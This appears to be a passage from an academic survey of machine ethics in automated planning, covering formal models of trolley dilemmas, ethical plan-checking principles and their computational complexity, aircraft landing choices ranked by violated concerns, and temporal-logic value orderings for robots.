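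These rules avoid both mistakes of the person-removing test because they follow the chain of events that actually occurred. Berreby and colleagues illustrate this with Suzy, who breaks a bottle with a stone while Billy stands ready to throw his own. Suzy caused the breakage, even though the bottle would have broken without her. Likewise, a train's crash with one man prevents its crash with the five even if another man would have stopped the train. The nausea a drug causes does not count against its cure, because the nausea plays no part in causing the cure.

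The rule for weighing harms is cruder because it compares one bad event with one good event at a time, by the number of people involved, and never adds them up. An action would pass even if it caused three separate accidents with one victim each to prevent one accident with two victims. The options also leave out doing nothing, so if the two groups on the tracks swap sizes, switching becomes impermissible as well and the program returns no answer set.

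The simpler language ensures that the program always reaches an answer. If the modeller fixes a finite number of people, track sections and time points, the rules have finitely many instances, and a solver can check every candidate. However, the language has no operators for knowledge, belief or intention. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord argue that systems of this kind easily become inconsistent when someone adds such operators as ordinary predicates, as in the case of Moe and the knife.

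Berreby and colleagues merge the clause about intention with the one about means because, they argue, using something as a means amounts to intending it. This condemns the push on both counts, which seems closer to ordinary judgement than saying that the agent pushes a man without intending him any harm. But the merged clause doesn't cover a harm that someone wants but does not need. The car that likes killing dogs wants the dog's death only for its own sake, so the program permits its action as it does the other car's.

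## Judging whole plans in the trolley cases

The theorem prover and the answer set program each judged a single act, a switch or a push. A planner returns a sequence of actions, and judging each one separately can rule out good plans or allow harmful ones. Lindner and colleagues give a utilitarian example. If every action has to increase the total good on its own, a planner can never accept a temporary loss, even one needed for the best outcome it can reach. A surgical robot, for instance, could not make its first incision. Steps that are harmless alone can also do harm together. Two medicines may each be safe but kill a patient who takes both, and checking each dose separately would miss the danger.

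Their 2019 paper therefore applies six ethical principles to complete plans and analyzes how hard it is to check a plan against each one.

### The two cases as planning tasks

Their planning language adds three things to classical planning. Variables can have more than two values, an action's effects can depend on the current state, and timed events happen at fixed moments without anyone choosing them. Timed events let the modeller describe a trolley that keeps rolling while the agent stands still. The designer assigns numbers called utilities to facts and actions.

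The switch case has four variables: the lever (left or right), the tram (at the start, on the left track or on the right track), the five men (alive or dead) and the one man (alive or dead). The lever starts on the right. The agent's only action, *pull*, moves it to the other side. A timed event, *advance*, happens at moments 1 and 2. If the tram is at the start, *advance* moves it onto the track that the lever selects. If the tram is already on a track, *advance* makes it kill whoever is there. The goal is that the five men are alive.

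| Moment | The agent pulls the lever | The agent does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lever on the left | Lever on the right |
| 1 | Tram on the left track | Tram on the right track |
| 2 | One man dies | Five men die |
| Final utility | 5 − 1 = 4 | 1 − 5 = −4 |

The five men count as 5 if they are alive and −5 if they are dead, and the one man counts as 1 or −1. Everything else in the switch case has a utility of 0, including the act of pulling.

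The footbridge case needs only two variables. The big man is either on the bridge or dead on the track, and the five men are alive or dead. The action *push* moves him from the bridge to the track. *Advance* happens at moment 1 and kills the five if he is still on the bridge. The final utilities are again 4 with the push and −4 without it. Pushing itself also has a utility of −1, but the totals count only the facts in the final state.

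### Six principles and their verdicts

Call a fact bad if its utility is negative. The six principles permit a plan under these conditions:

- **Deontological:** no action in the plan has a negative utility.
- **Utilitarian:** no reachable state has a higher total utility than the plan's final state.
- **Do-no-harm:** every bad fact in the final state would still be true at the end, whichever of the plan's actions the agent left out.
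- **Asimovian:** for every bad fact in the final state, no alternative plan avoids that fact. The name comes from Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction.
- **Do-no-instrumental-harm:** no bad fact in the final state is a means to a goal.
- **Double effect:** the plan satisfies the deontological principle, at least one goal fact has a positive utility, no goal fact has a negative one, the plan satisfies do-no-instrumental-harm, and the total utility of the final state is above 0.

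Doing nothing gets the same verdicts in both cases:

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Utilitarian | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
| Asimovian | Impermissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permissible | Impermissible | Permissible |
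| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |

Three of the principles separate the pull from the push, as most people do. The deontological principle does so only because the modeller gave pushing a utility of −1 and pulling a utility of 0. Do-no-instrumental-harm derives the difference from what happens in the model. In the 2018 workshop version of the paper, Lindner and colleagues point out that principles can agree for different reasons, since the push is impermissible under one because pushing someone is wrong, under another because it causes a death, and under a third because it uses that death as a means.

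The utilitarian verdicts depend on which states count as reachable. All six people are alive in the initial state, so its total utility is 6, and no plan can match that. In the paper, only the states after the tram has finished its run count, because it will finish whatever the agent chooses. These states don't have to satisfy the planner's goal. If the best one doesn't, the utilitarian principle rules out every plan that reaches the goal.

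The Asimovian principle treats each harm separately and also considers alternatives that miss the goal. No option is permissible under it, because doing nothing would avoid the one death that pulling the lever causes, and pulling would avoid the five deaths that result from doing nothing. Harm Avoidance, from Limarga and colleagues, is almost the same rule, but it compares only plans that reach the goal. Every plan that saves the five kills the one man, so his death counts as unavoidable and Harm Avoidance permits both the pull and the push.

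In the footbridge case, double effect also leaves the agent without a permissible option, since doing nothing ends with a total of −4. Doing nothing is not strictly a plan here because it does not achieve the goal, but the authors judge it under other principles, and an agent that may not push can only do nothing. The traditional doctrine does not normally condemn someone for refusing to push.

Another problem with the last condition of double effect is that it counts facts the plan never touches. The paper describes the condition as requiring the effects of the action to be good overall, but the formula adds up every fact in the final state. Suppose the two groups in the switch case change places, so that pulling saves one man and kills five. The total is −4, and the plan fails. Now add to the model ten living people who are nowhere near the tracks, each with a utility of 1. The total rises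 to 6, and double effect permits the agent to kill five people to save one. Conversely, if ten people have already died elsewhere, the original pull ends with a total of −6, and the agent may not save the five. A designer can avoid both results by comparing the plan's final total with the total after doing nothing. The original pull is then better than doing nothing by 8, however many bystanders the model includes.

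### Leaving out actions and effects

Do-no-harm and do-no-instrumental-harm both depend on what would have happened otherwise. A program checks this by rerunning the plan with parts removed. If a later action then lacks its preconditions, the program skips it and continues.

The program looks for avoidable harm by leaving out actions. Without the pull, the one man lives, so his death was avoidable. Leaving out the whole plan does not always reveal avoidable harm. Suppose the gas is on in a kitchen, and a robot turns it off, cleans the hob and turns it on again. If the robot had done nothing, the gas would still be on, but if it had skipped only the last step, the gas would be off. The definition therefore counts a harm as unavoidable only if it would remain whichever subset of the actions the agent skipped.

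The principle applies only to the final state, so a robot is allowed to injure someone as long as it heals them later. To forbid temporary harm, a modeller can add a fact that becomes true when the injury happens and stays true.

To test whether an effect is a means, the program keeps the actions but deletes that effect. If the push no longer leaves the man dead on the track, the trolley kills the five. His death is therefore a means to saving them. In the switch case, the trolley is on the left track whether or not it kills the man there, so deleting his death does not affect the five.

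This also avoids the error in Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's STRIPS test in the example of the broken lock and the plants in another room. If the program deletes the broken lock, the robot doesn't fetch the parcel but still waters the plants, so the broken lock was not a means to watering them.

Deleting an effect is more complicated when several actions produce it. For instance, a lamp and a candle both light a room, making an object visible. In a second example, someone presses a button twice, and each press toggles a light. The light starts off, and the goal is for it to be off at the end.

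| Effect deleted from | Lamp and candle | Two presses of a button |
|---|---|---|
| Neither action | Object visible | Light off |
| The first action | Object visible | Light on |
| The second action | Object visible | Light on |
| Both actions | Object not visible | Light off |

Deleting one effect at a time would miss the lamp and the candle, and deleting every occurrence at once would miss the button, so the definition covers all subsets. A plan with n actions has 2^n subsets, so a plan with 20 actions has 1,048,576.

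These subsets still concern only one fact at a time. The test works for the lamp and the candle, which both make the same fact true, but not for the trapdoor that drops two men in front of a trolley, because their deaths are two different facts. Do-no-instrumental-harm therefore permits the agent to open the trapdoor. A program would have to delete combinations of different harms to detect this case.

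Even the verdict on the push depends on how the modeller describes it. The authors combine the man's fall and his death in a single fact. Suppose instead that he lands on the track alive and the trolley then kills him as it hits him and stops. If the program deletes only his death, he still blocks the trolley and the five still live, so his death counts as a side effect. The agent needs the man's body to block the trolley but does not, strictly, need him to die. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. The modeller can restore the original verdict by marking the man's presence in the trolley's path as bad.

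Do-no-instrumental-harm can forbid a plan that do-no-harm permits, even though it forbids only some harms. Lindner and colleagues show this with an abstract counterexample, which a flood can illustrate. A hut will flood tonight whatever anyone does, and the village below it will stay dry. An engineer opens a gate that sends water towards the village and also floods the hut at once, and the hut's cellar takes the water. The village stays dry, but only because the hut flooded. Do-no-harm permits this plan, since the hut would have flooded anyway, but do-no-instrumental-harm forbids it. The Asimovian principle is stricter than do-no-harm. Leaving out some actions is one way to form an alternative plan, so if no alternative plan avoids a harm, the agent could not have avoided it by skipping steps.

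### How hard it is to check a plan

Checking the deontological principle takes time in proportion to the plan's length.

Checking do-no-harm is co-NP-complete. A "no" answer has a short proof, which consists of a bad fact and a list of actions to leave out. Anyone can run the shortened plan and see that the harm does not occur. A "yes" answer has no such shortcut that anyone knows of. To show that the problem is as hard as any in co-NP, the authors translate a logic puzzle called 3SAT into a plan. The puzzle lists clauses such as "x or y or not z" and asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The plan works like this, with a warning light standing in for the abstract fact in the proof:

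1. For each variable, one action makes it true. If the agent leaves out that action, the variable stays false, so each subset of these actions is one possible choice of values.
2. For each clause, one action records whether the clause is true.
3. The next action achieves the goal and turns on the warning light if every clause is true.
4. The last action turns the light off. The only bad fact is that the light is off.

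The complete plan ends with the light off. The agent could have avoided this only by leaving out step 4 and choosing values that satisfy every clause. The plan is therefore permissible if and only if the puzzle has no solution. (In the printed proof, step 3 turns the light off instead of on, which would make the harm unavoidable in every case.)

A similar argument, using effects instead of actions, shows that do-no-instrumental-harm is co-NP-complete. Double effect is also co-NP-complete, because its other four conditions are quick to check.

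Checking whether a plan is permissible under the utilitarian principle is PSPACE-complete, and it can be as hard as planning even when the plan has only one action. The proof starts from any planning problem and adds two facts worth 1 each, while everything else is worth 0. The agent can always make the first fact true, but it can make the second true only after solving the original problem. The new goal requires only the first fact, so a one-step plan can achieve it with a total of 1. That plan is permissible if and only if no plan can reach a total of 2, which means that the original problem has no solution.

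Checking a plan against the Asimovian principle is also PSPACE-complete. For each harm, the program runs a planner to find out whether the agent could have avoided it. Even checking the empty plan can therefore require solving a hard planning problem. For example, if the only bad fact is that some goal has not been achieved, doing nothing is permissible only if the goal is already true or no plan can achieve it.

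A journal version of the paper appeared in 2020. Stenseke and Balkenius report in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms* that it found deontology takes linear time, whether based on acts or on goals, and utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. They contrast this with a 2005 analysis by C. J. Reynolds, in which both kinds of ethics take exponential time in the worst case. The two results need not conflict, because reading a plan is fast when the designer has already labelled every action as good or bad, but working out those labels may be slow.

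Stenseke and Balkenius also measured how much work a program saves by storing its decisions as rules. They simulated ten situations with several possible actions each. One program tried every action, then compared all the results each time it had to choose. Another did the same until it found the best action, which it stored as a rule such as "in situation X, do Y". The second program made equally good choices with a twentieth of the work. But both programs had to perform every action once to learn its value, including the worst ones, which would be unacceptable if the actions could kill someone.

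### Complete knowledge, and goals as intentions

All six principles start from a single initial state, and every action has a predictable result. The agent therefore knows everything, and the objective and subjective oughts coincide. Suppose instead that the bystander cannot see the side track, which may be empty. The deontological, utilitarian, double effect and do-no-instrumental-harm principles permit pulling the lever in both possible worlds. Do-no-harm and the Asimovian principle permit it if the track is empty and forbid it if the man is there.

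A designer then has to choose between two rules. The first allows any plan that the agent does not know to be impermissible, so a bystander who follows do-no-harm may pull the lever even if this kills a man she couldn't see. The second allows only plans that she knows to be permissible. Under do-no-harm, she has to let the five die, even if the side track is empty. Under the Asimovian principle, the second rule allows her no plan at all. Because the framework does not model ignorance, none of the six principles gives an agent a reason to look at the track first.

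The framework also treats an agent's goals as its only intentions, whereas Govindarajulu and Bringsjord use a separate logical operator for intention. Double effect therefore rejects the car that likes killing dogs only if someone has written the dog's death into its goal. A car that has learned to like killing dogs might have the same stated goal as the other car.

Double effect also causes trouble for ordinary goals, because it requires at least one goal fact with a positive moral utility. If delivering a parcel is morally neutral, every plan to deliver it is impermissible, even a harmless one. A designer can give the delivery a small positive value, but then the moral utilities also have to represent what the robot's owner wants.

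The means test also takes only the agent's goals into account. Suppose the agent on the footbridge has the goal of finishing its shift, not saving the five, and chooses the plan with the highest total utility. It will still push the man, because pushing him gives a utility of 4 instead of −4. But his death is not a means to the agent's goal, so do-no-instrumental-harm permits the push.

### Searching for permissible plans

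A planner could generate plans and check each until it finds a permissible one. *Moral Planning* (Benninger, 2018), a student project supervised by Lindner and Mattmüller, compared this with guiding the search away from harm. The usual search method, A*, extends the partial plan with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. Benninger adds a penalty for each avoidable harm. The planner cannot simply discard a harmful partial plan, because a later action might undo the harm.

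The test problems came from Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes crates onto marked squares. In Benninger's version, the player can also crush a cat or leave a crate on a railway line and cause a train crash. The times in this table are for a search that checks only finished plans and has no estimate of the remaining cost:

| Problem | Steps, ordinary plan | Steps, permissible plan | Time, ordinary | Time, permissible |
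|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: an avoidable crash | 8 | 10 | 0.001 s | 0.002 s |
| 2: a cat and an unavoidable crash | 7 | 9 | 0.001 s | 0.035 s |
| 3: a cat and a long detour | 5 | 22 | 0.001 s | 0.216 s |
| 4: problem 3 with an unavoidable crash | 5 | 22 | 0.001 s | 851 s |

The last two rows show how "yes" and "no" answers differ. The program almost immediately rejects a plan that kills the cat, because it first checks what would have happened if the player had done nothing, and the cat would have lived. In problem 3, the plan it accepts ends without harm, so there is nothing to test. In problem 4, every plan ends with a crash, so before accepting the 22-step plan, the program has to confirm that none of its 4,194,304 partial plans would have prevented the crash.

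Guiding the search helped only when the guidance took little computation. With a penalty that counted harms regardless of who caused them, the search took 744 seconds on problem 4. The three versions that tested partial plans during the search did not finish within an hour.

One of Benninger's examples also raises doubts about the definition of do-no-harm. A crate stands on the railway line, where a train will hit it. The player steps right twice and pushes a different crate up onto its goal. The player seems only to have allowed the crash, since it would have happened anyway. The definition still counts the crash as avoidable, because if the player had left out the first step, the remaining instructions, "right" and "push up", would have accidentally pushed the crate on the line out of the train's way. The plan is therefore impermissible, although standing still would have been permissible.

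The verdict changes if the actions name exact squares, as in "walk from square A to square B". Without the first step, the later ones are impossible and the accident does not happen, so the program permits the plan. Benninger treats this as a fault and rewrites the actions, after which the planner finds a plan that clears the line first. I think the verdict before the rewrite is closer to the purpose of the principle, which is supposed to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Either way, a moral verdict should not depend on whether a programmer writes "step right" or "walk to square B".

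### Building the principles into the task and explaining verdicts

In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022), Krarup, Lindner and colleagues rewrite the planning task so that an ordinary planner can find only permissible plans. For the deontological principle, they delete the bad actions. For the utilitarian principle, a program goes through combinations of facts in descending order of total utility and uses a planner to check whether the agent can reach each one. If the first reachable combination does not include the original goal, no plan is permissible. The number of combinations doubles with each extra variable, so this search is practical only for small tasks.

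For do-no-harm, they add a flag for each bad fact. An action that makes the fact true raises the flag, and an action that makes it false lowers it. The new goal excludes any final state where a bad fact is true and its flag is up. This avoids testing millions of subsets. Under this rule, the player who ignores the crate on the railway line does nothing wrong. But the flag records only the direct effects of the agent's own actions. In the 2019 model of the switch, a timed event kills the man, so pulling the switch would raise no flag. Krarup and colleagues use a simpler model in which pulling has the immediate effect that one person will die. The modeller therefore has to trace delayed harms by hand.

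Their system also explains its verdicts. Suppose a plan has three actions, and the second and third are bad. Under the deontological principle, either bad action is a sufficient reason for the plan to be impermissible. Removing only one would leave the plan impermissible, so the system can also report that the user has to avoid both. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), the badness of lying is both a sufficient and a necessary reason for rejecting a plan.

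Users can also ask why the robot chose one plan instead of another. Krarup and colleagues take an example from the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired jewel thief uses his care robot to commit burglaries. He plans a heist to impress a woman, and he might ask the robot why they are not buying her flowers instead. The system makes a new plan that includes the flowers and shows how the two plans differ ethically. In a user study, both kinds of explanation helped people understand the robot's moral reasoning, and comparisons with another plan worked better in some circumstances.

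How informative an explanation can be to the user depends on the principle behind it. An explanation based on do-no-instrumental-harm can show how a death contributes to the goal, but under the deontological principle the only explanation for rejecting the push is that pushing is bad, a judgment the modeller entered by hand.

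## Ranking plans by the values they violate

A permissibility test can rule out every option an agent has, as double effect did on the footbridge, where it forbade both pushing the man and doing nothing. An aircraft running out of fuel has to land somewhere, so it needs a way to find the least bad plan. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) describe an agent that ranks its plans by the principles they break. They verify that it picks the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". An earlier paper by the same group, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, works through three cases for an unmanned aircraft.

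### An aircraft low on fuel

The aircraft's decisions come from a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are its information about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term aims, and its intentions are the aims it is currently pursuing. A programmer usually gives such an agent a library of ready-made plans rather than having it search for its own. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. For example, if another aircraft approaches head-on while the agent is cruising, the agent turns right, as the Rules of the Air require.

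Dennis and colleagues assume that these normal plans are ethical. Ethical reasoning starts only when no plan in the library applies, or when the agent has tried the applicable ones and they have failed. The agent then asks an external planner for new plans, and the planner labels each one with the ethical concerns it risks violating. (In the prototype, the planner's answers were written by hand for each case.)

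In the fuel case, the agent cannot find a safe landing site, and the planner returns three options. A higher rank means a graver violation:

| Landing site | Concerns at risk |
|---|---|
| Field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), the 500-feet rule on low flying (2), the aircraft itself (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), the 500-feet rule (2) |
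| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), the 500-feet rule (2) |

The agent compares plans from the gravest rank downwards. At the first rank where two plans violate different numbers of concerns, the plan with fewer violations is more ethical. For example, an aircraft can land on a road, in a field with people, or in a field with power lines. Landing in the field with people violates more concerns of rank 5 than the other two plans, so the agent rejects it. The other two plans are equal at rank 4, but landing in the field with power lines also violates a concern of rank 3, so the aircraft lands on the road.

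Dennis (2023) words the rule slightly differently in the slides *Verifiable Machine Ethics*. This version compares the worst concern that only one plan violates with the worst that only the other violates. If these are equally bad, the plan with more violations is worse. Both versions choose the road, but they can differ in other cases. Suppose plan A violates one concern of rank 4 and one of rank 3, while plan B violates a different concern of rank 4 and two of rank 1. The earlier rule ranks B higher because B has no violation of rank 3, whereas the slides' version ranks A higher because A has two violations and B has three.

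The ranks depend on the phase of flight. "Do not harm people" is too abstract for an agent to apply directly, since moving ten metres to the left may injure someone when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. The designer therefore lists and ranks the concrete outcomes that would violate each principle while the aircraft is taxiing, cruising or landing.

### Checking every run of the program

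A model checker can test such an agent by exploring every run of its program, including every combination of things it might perceive. The earlier paper does this for a different case, in which an unknown aircraft approaches head-on and matches the agent's turn to the right. The planner then offers three ways out:

- Turn left. This violates the rule about turning right (2).
- Return to base. This risks a collision with an aircraft (4).
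- Make an emergency landing. This risks a collision with an aircraft (4), a collision with objects on the ground (3) and a breach of the 500-feet rule (2).

In the model, the intruder can appear or disappear at any point, so each plan may succeed or fail. For each of the four concerns, Dennis and colleagues verified a formula requiring that whenever the agent believes its chosen plan violates that concern, it also believes that every plan it has not yet tried violates a concern at least as grave. Each check covered 54 states and took between 21 and 25 seconds.

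These formulas are weaker than the ranking rule. If the left turn has failed, the rule selects the return to base, which has one violation, over the emergency landing, which has three. But an agent that chose the landing would also satisfy all four formulas, because the return to base also violates a concern of rank 4. The authors say that further formulas of the same kind can establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice. Dennis lists broader checks from the later work. One used anonymous plans with every combination of violated concerns. Another varied which plans were available and confirmed that the aircraft landed on a road only if there was no field to land in.

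All of these results are relative to what the agent believes, so they concern something close to the subjective ought. If the planner has not detected people on the road, even a fully verified aircraft will land on them. The rule also gives the agent no reason to fly over the road and look before landing, because it ranks only the plans the planner returns, using the planner's labels.

### Values as statements about a whole plan

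The planner's labels do much of the ethical work for the aircraft. Grandi, Lorini and colleagues (2022), in *Logic-Based Ethical Planning*, let a program work out the violations itself. They write values as formulas of linear temporal logic, which describes how facts change over a sequence of states. A plan's actions have predictable effects, so each plan produces exactly one such sequence, called its history. The main operators are:

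- X p, "next p": p is true at the next moment.
- G p, "always p": p is true at every moment from now to the end of the history.
- F p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later moment in the history.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later moment, and p is true at every moment before that.

(The printed definition of G lacks a negation, so read literally it means "never".)

For example, G ¬injured means that nobody is ever injured. A robot that injures someone and later heals them violates this value, although the do-no-harm principle of Lindner and colleagues would permit its plan. A formula can also cover the combined effect of several actions. The formula G ¬(took A ∧ took B) rules out giving a patient two medicines that are safe separately but deadly together. The paper's own examples include a rule to close external doors immediately after opening them in cold weather,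 which we can write as G((cold ∧ open) → X ¬open).

Sometimes no plan satisfies all of an agent's values, which Grandi and colleagues call a moral conflict. Choosing the plan that violates the fewest values treats all values as equally important. If a robot can satisfy either "do not kill humans" or "do not leave the door open" but not both, each option violates one value, so the two rank equally under this rule.

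The authors therefore arrange the values in priority levels, with the most important at level 1. To compare two plans, a program starts at level 1 and goes down until it finds a level where the plans satisfy different values. This is a lexicographic comparison, like ordering words by their first letter and using later letters only to break ties. There are two ways to decide between the plans at that level:

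- The qualitative version prefers a plan if it satisfies everything that the other satisfies and something more. If each plan satisfies a value that the other violates, neither is better.
- The quantitative version prefers the plan that satisfies more values.

The quantitative version can compare any two plans, but its users must choose carefully which values share a level. Suppose "do not kill humans", "do not leave the door open" and "do not leave the light on" are all at level 1. A plan whose only violation is killing someone then ranks above one that kills no one but leaves the door open and the light on, because it violates one value rather than two. The qualitative version doesn't rank the killing plan higher, but it doesn't rank it lower either.

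### A hospital robot at three levels of morality

Robots also have aims related to their jobs, which Grandi and colleagues call desires and write in the same temporal language. A number called the morality level determines where the desires rank among the values. With two levels of values, a morality level of 3 puts the desires last, 2 puts them between the two levels, and 1 puts them first.

Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds someone in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound an air horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Let us add a third plan, in which the robot goes back and speeds round a blind corner. This is dangerous but annoys nobody. The robot has two values, G ¬dangerous at level 1 and G ¬annoying at level 2, and one desire, F(arrived ∧ ¬delayed):

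| Plan | Never dangerous | Never annoying | Arrives without delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Yes | Yes | No |
| Horn | Yes, unless near the theatre | No | Yes |
| Speed round the corner | No | Yes | Yes |

No plan satisfies all three formulas, so the choice depends on their order:

| Morality level | Order of comparison | Far from the theatre | Near the theatre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Danger, annoyance, delay | Ask | Ask |
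| 2 | Danger, delay, annoyance | Horn | Ask |
| 1 | Delay, danger, annoyance | Horn | Speed round the corner |

In the bottom right entry, asking is eliminated first because it causes a delay. The horn and the corner are both on time and both dangerous, so the comparison moves down to annoyance, where the corner does better. The authors recommend restricting this robot to levels 2 and 3, so that its goal can never override safety.

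With only one desire, asking and giving up rank equally, since neither gets the blood there on time. The original example avoids this with a second desire, F arrived, which gives the robot a reason to arrive late rather than not at all.

The paper suggests lowering the robot's morality level from 3 to 2 when it is carrying blood to an ongoing surgery. The resulting behaviour is sensible, but the name "morality level" is odd, because a robot that annoys a visitor to save a patient is not being less moral. The patient's life is a moral reason for speed. A designer could express that reason as a value, "if a surgery is waiting for blood, the blood arrives in time", and rank it above politeness at every morality level. The level would then be needed only for the robot's ordinary errands.

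This kind of ranking is also easy to explain, because a single value or set of values decides between any two plans that differ in rank. For example, the robot can report that it asked instead of using the horn because the horn is dangerous near the theatre.

### When other agents' plans are unknown

A year later, Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values*, extended the model to several agents who act at the same time and share the same values. If a central planner chooses everyone's actions, the joint plan still has a single history, and the earlier method applies. An agent that plans alone doesn't know what the others will do, so each of its plans can lead to many histories. The paper defines four ways to judge such a plan:

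- **Optimistic:** judge the plan by the best history it could lead to.
- **Pessimistic:** judge it by the worst history it could lead to.
- **Active blameworthiness:** the agent is blameworthy for violating a value if its plan guarantees the violation whatever the others do, although the agents could have satisfied the value together.
- **Passive blameworthiness:** the agent is blameworthy if, for some choice by the others, the value is violated and the agent could have prevented this by acting differently.

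In one of the paper's examples, several agents have the goal of getting a bin emptied, and any of them can do it. The criteria disagree about whether an agent should bother:

| | Do nothing | Empty the bin |
|---|---|---|
| Best outcome | Bin emptied by someone else | Bin emptied |
| Worst outcome | Bin still full | Bin emptied |
| Actively blameworthy | No | No |
| Passively blameworthy | Yes | No |

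The optimistic criterion gives an agent no reason to empty the bin, because somebody else might empty it. Active blame gives no reason either, because doing nothing does not guarantee that the bin stays full. The pessimistic criterion and passive blame both favour emptying it.

The same reasoning applies to the neighbours of Kitty Genovese, who had no default obligation to call the police. A neighbour who stays silent is passively blameworthy because he could have called and the others might stay silent too.

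Pessimism fails to distinguish between plans in the paper's other example, where a childcare robot called Rob looks after two children, Adam and Beth. One of the shared values is that nobody takes a toy from anyone else. Rob starts with all the toys. Whatever he does, Adam might block his moves while Beth breaks as many rules as she can, so all his plans have equally bad worst outcomes. The other three criteria count against any plan in which Rob himself takes a toy, because it guarantees a violation.

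Passive blame also has a weakness, because it does not depend on what the agent could have known. In the third coin puzzle, suppose the dealer is another agent who chooses which way up to place the coin. Whatever the bettor does, the dealer could place the coin so that she fails to win but a different bet would have won. She is therefore passively blameworthy for betting on heads, for betting on tails and for refraining. She had the causal ability to win but not the epistemic ability, and passive blame requires only causal ability.

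Grandi and colleagues define the two kinds of blame but do not use them to rank plans. A designer could do this with the priority levels by treating "I am not blameworthy for violating v" as a value at the same level as v. The agents in both papers know all the facts about their surroundings. The later paper proposes adding operators for knowledge, partly for systems like ChatGPT, whose ethical violations it describes as mostly epistemic, such as misleading users or revealing sensitive information.

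### Easy to compare, hard to optimise

Comparing two given plans is in P when there is one agent. A program simulates both plans, checks which formulas are true in each history, and goes down the priority levels. The other problems are much harder:

| Problem | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Is one single-agent plan at least as good as another? | In P |
| Do the values conflict, so that no plan satisfies them all? | PSPACE-complete |
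| Is this a smallest possible sacrifice of values? | PSPACE-complete |
| Does a better plan exist within a given length? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is one plan at least as good as another, by the optimistic or pessimistic criterion? | PSPACE-complete |
| Is the agent actively or passively blameworthy for a value? | PSPACE-complete |

The second row follows from ordinary planning. If an agent's only value is to reach some goal, its values conflict exactly when no plan reaches the goal. So even recognising a dilemma can be as hard as planning.

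In the fifth row, the program does not know what the other agents will do. Even comparing two plans is then PSPACE-complete, because the program has to search through the other agents' possible actions for the best or worst outcome. Grandi and colleagues point out that any reasonable ordering based on blame would be at least as hard.

The result about better plans depends on how long the plans can be. A limit of a million steps takes only seven digits to write, so a plan can be far longer than the description of the problem. The proof in the 2022 paper keeps whole plans in memory, which could take too much space. A program can avoid this by building the plan one action at a time and storing only the current state and the progress of each formula. If the designer limits plans to a length comparable to the description, the problem is in NP, since a better plan is then a short proof that one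 exists. The problem is still hard in the worst case, but the shorter limit suits a delivery robot better than one that allows millions of steps.

### A scratch that outweighs a crash

Strict priority means that the smallest loss on a higher value outweighs any gain on lower ones. Suppose the aircraft can land on a road, where its wing will scratch critical infrastructure (4), or in a field, where it will destroy a barn (3) and itself (1). The rule selects the field because the ranking depends only on which concerns a plan violates, not how badly it violates them.

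Probability makes this worse because the planner labels plans with the concerns they risk violating. A one-in-a-million chance of hitting a person counts as a rank 5 violation, so the aircraft would choose a landing that is certain to damage a town's power supply over one that carries that chance. Almost every landing carries some small risk to people, so the planner has to ignore risks below some threshold. Whoever sets the threshold makes an ethical decision that is not part of the ranking.

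Temporal formulas have a similar problem with repetition. G ¬annoying is false after one blast of the horn, and further blasts don't change that. Once the hospital robot has annoyed someone, this value gives it no reason to stop. Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that their system is less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to varying degrees.

The 2023 paper defends strict priority over numerical weights on the grounds that it guarantees that lesser values, such as politeness, can never override safety, however many of them are at stake. This is a good reason to rank "nobody suffers a serious injury" first, but a much weaker reason to rank "nobody suffers any harm" first, because avoiding a bruise would then outweigh all the lower-ranked values combined.

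A designer can therefore divide a value into grades and put them at different levels. For example, "no serious injury" could come first, "the blood arrives in time" second and "no bruises" third. A bruise then no longer prevents an urgent delivery. The same method handles repetition, because "the horn sounds at most once" and "the horn sounds at most twice" can be separate values. Each grade still has a sharp boundary, where a slightly worse injury outweighs all the values ranked below it.

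Weighting norms lets a planner trade violations against other costs. Jones and Wray (2024), in *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, study a robot that patrols a simulated warehouse and should avoid entering a square occupied by a person. If this norm is a strict prohibition, the planner excludes such moves from its search. If it is a penalty added to the plan's cost, the robot may violate it to avoid a long detour. In a small example, going round a person costs 4 and going through the occupied square costs 2 plus the penalty. With a penalty of 1 the robot goes through, at a total cost of 3, and with a penalty of 3 it goes round, because going through would cost 5. The right penalty depends on the layout. In one patrol scenario, the robot avoids people if the penalty is above 4, and in another, designed as a dilemma, only if it is above 8.

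Weights can also imitate a strict order. If the hospital robot's three formulas have weights of 4, 2 and 1, a plan that satisfies only the first beats one that satisfies the other two, because 4 is more than 2 + 1. If the top weight is lowered to 2.5, the two lower formulas together outweigh it. To set weights, a designer has to decide how much each value is worth relative to the others, while priority levels require only a ranking.

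In *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues take another approach, for agents with a plan library. Their agents can break a norm if this brings higher utility or if they cannot otherwise achieve their goal. If only some versions of a plan break a norm, the agents rule out those versions and keep the rest. In the paper's flood example, one plan is to isolate a high-risk area and then evacuate everyone to another area, and a norm forbids evacuating people into an unsafe area. The agent keeps the plan but excludes unsafe destinations. It has to look ahead, because isolating an area makes the next one unsafe, so a destination that is safe when the agent chooses the plan may be unsafe by the time the evacuation starts.

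### Who chooses the order

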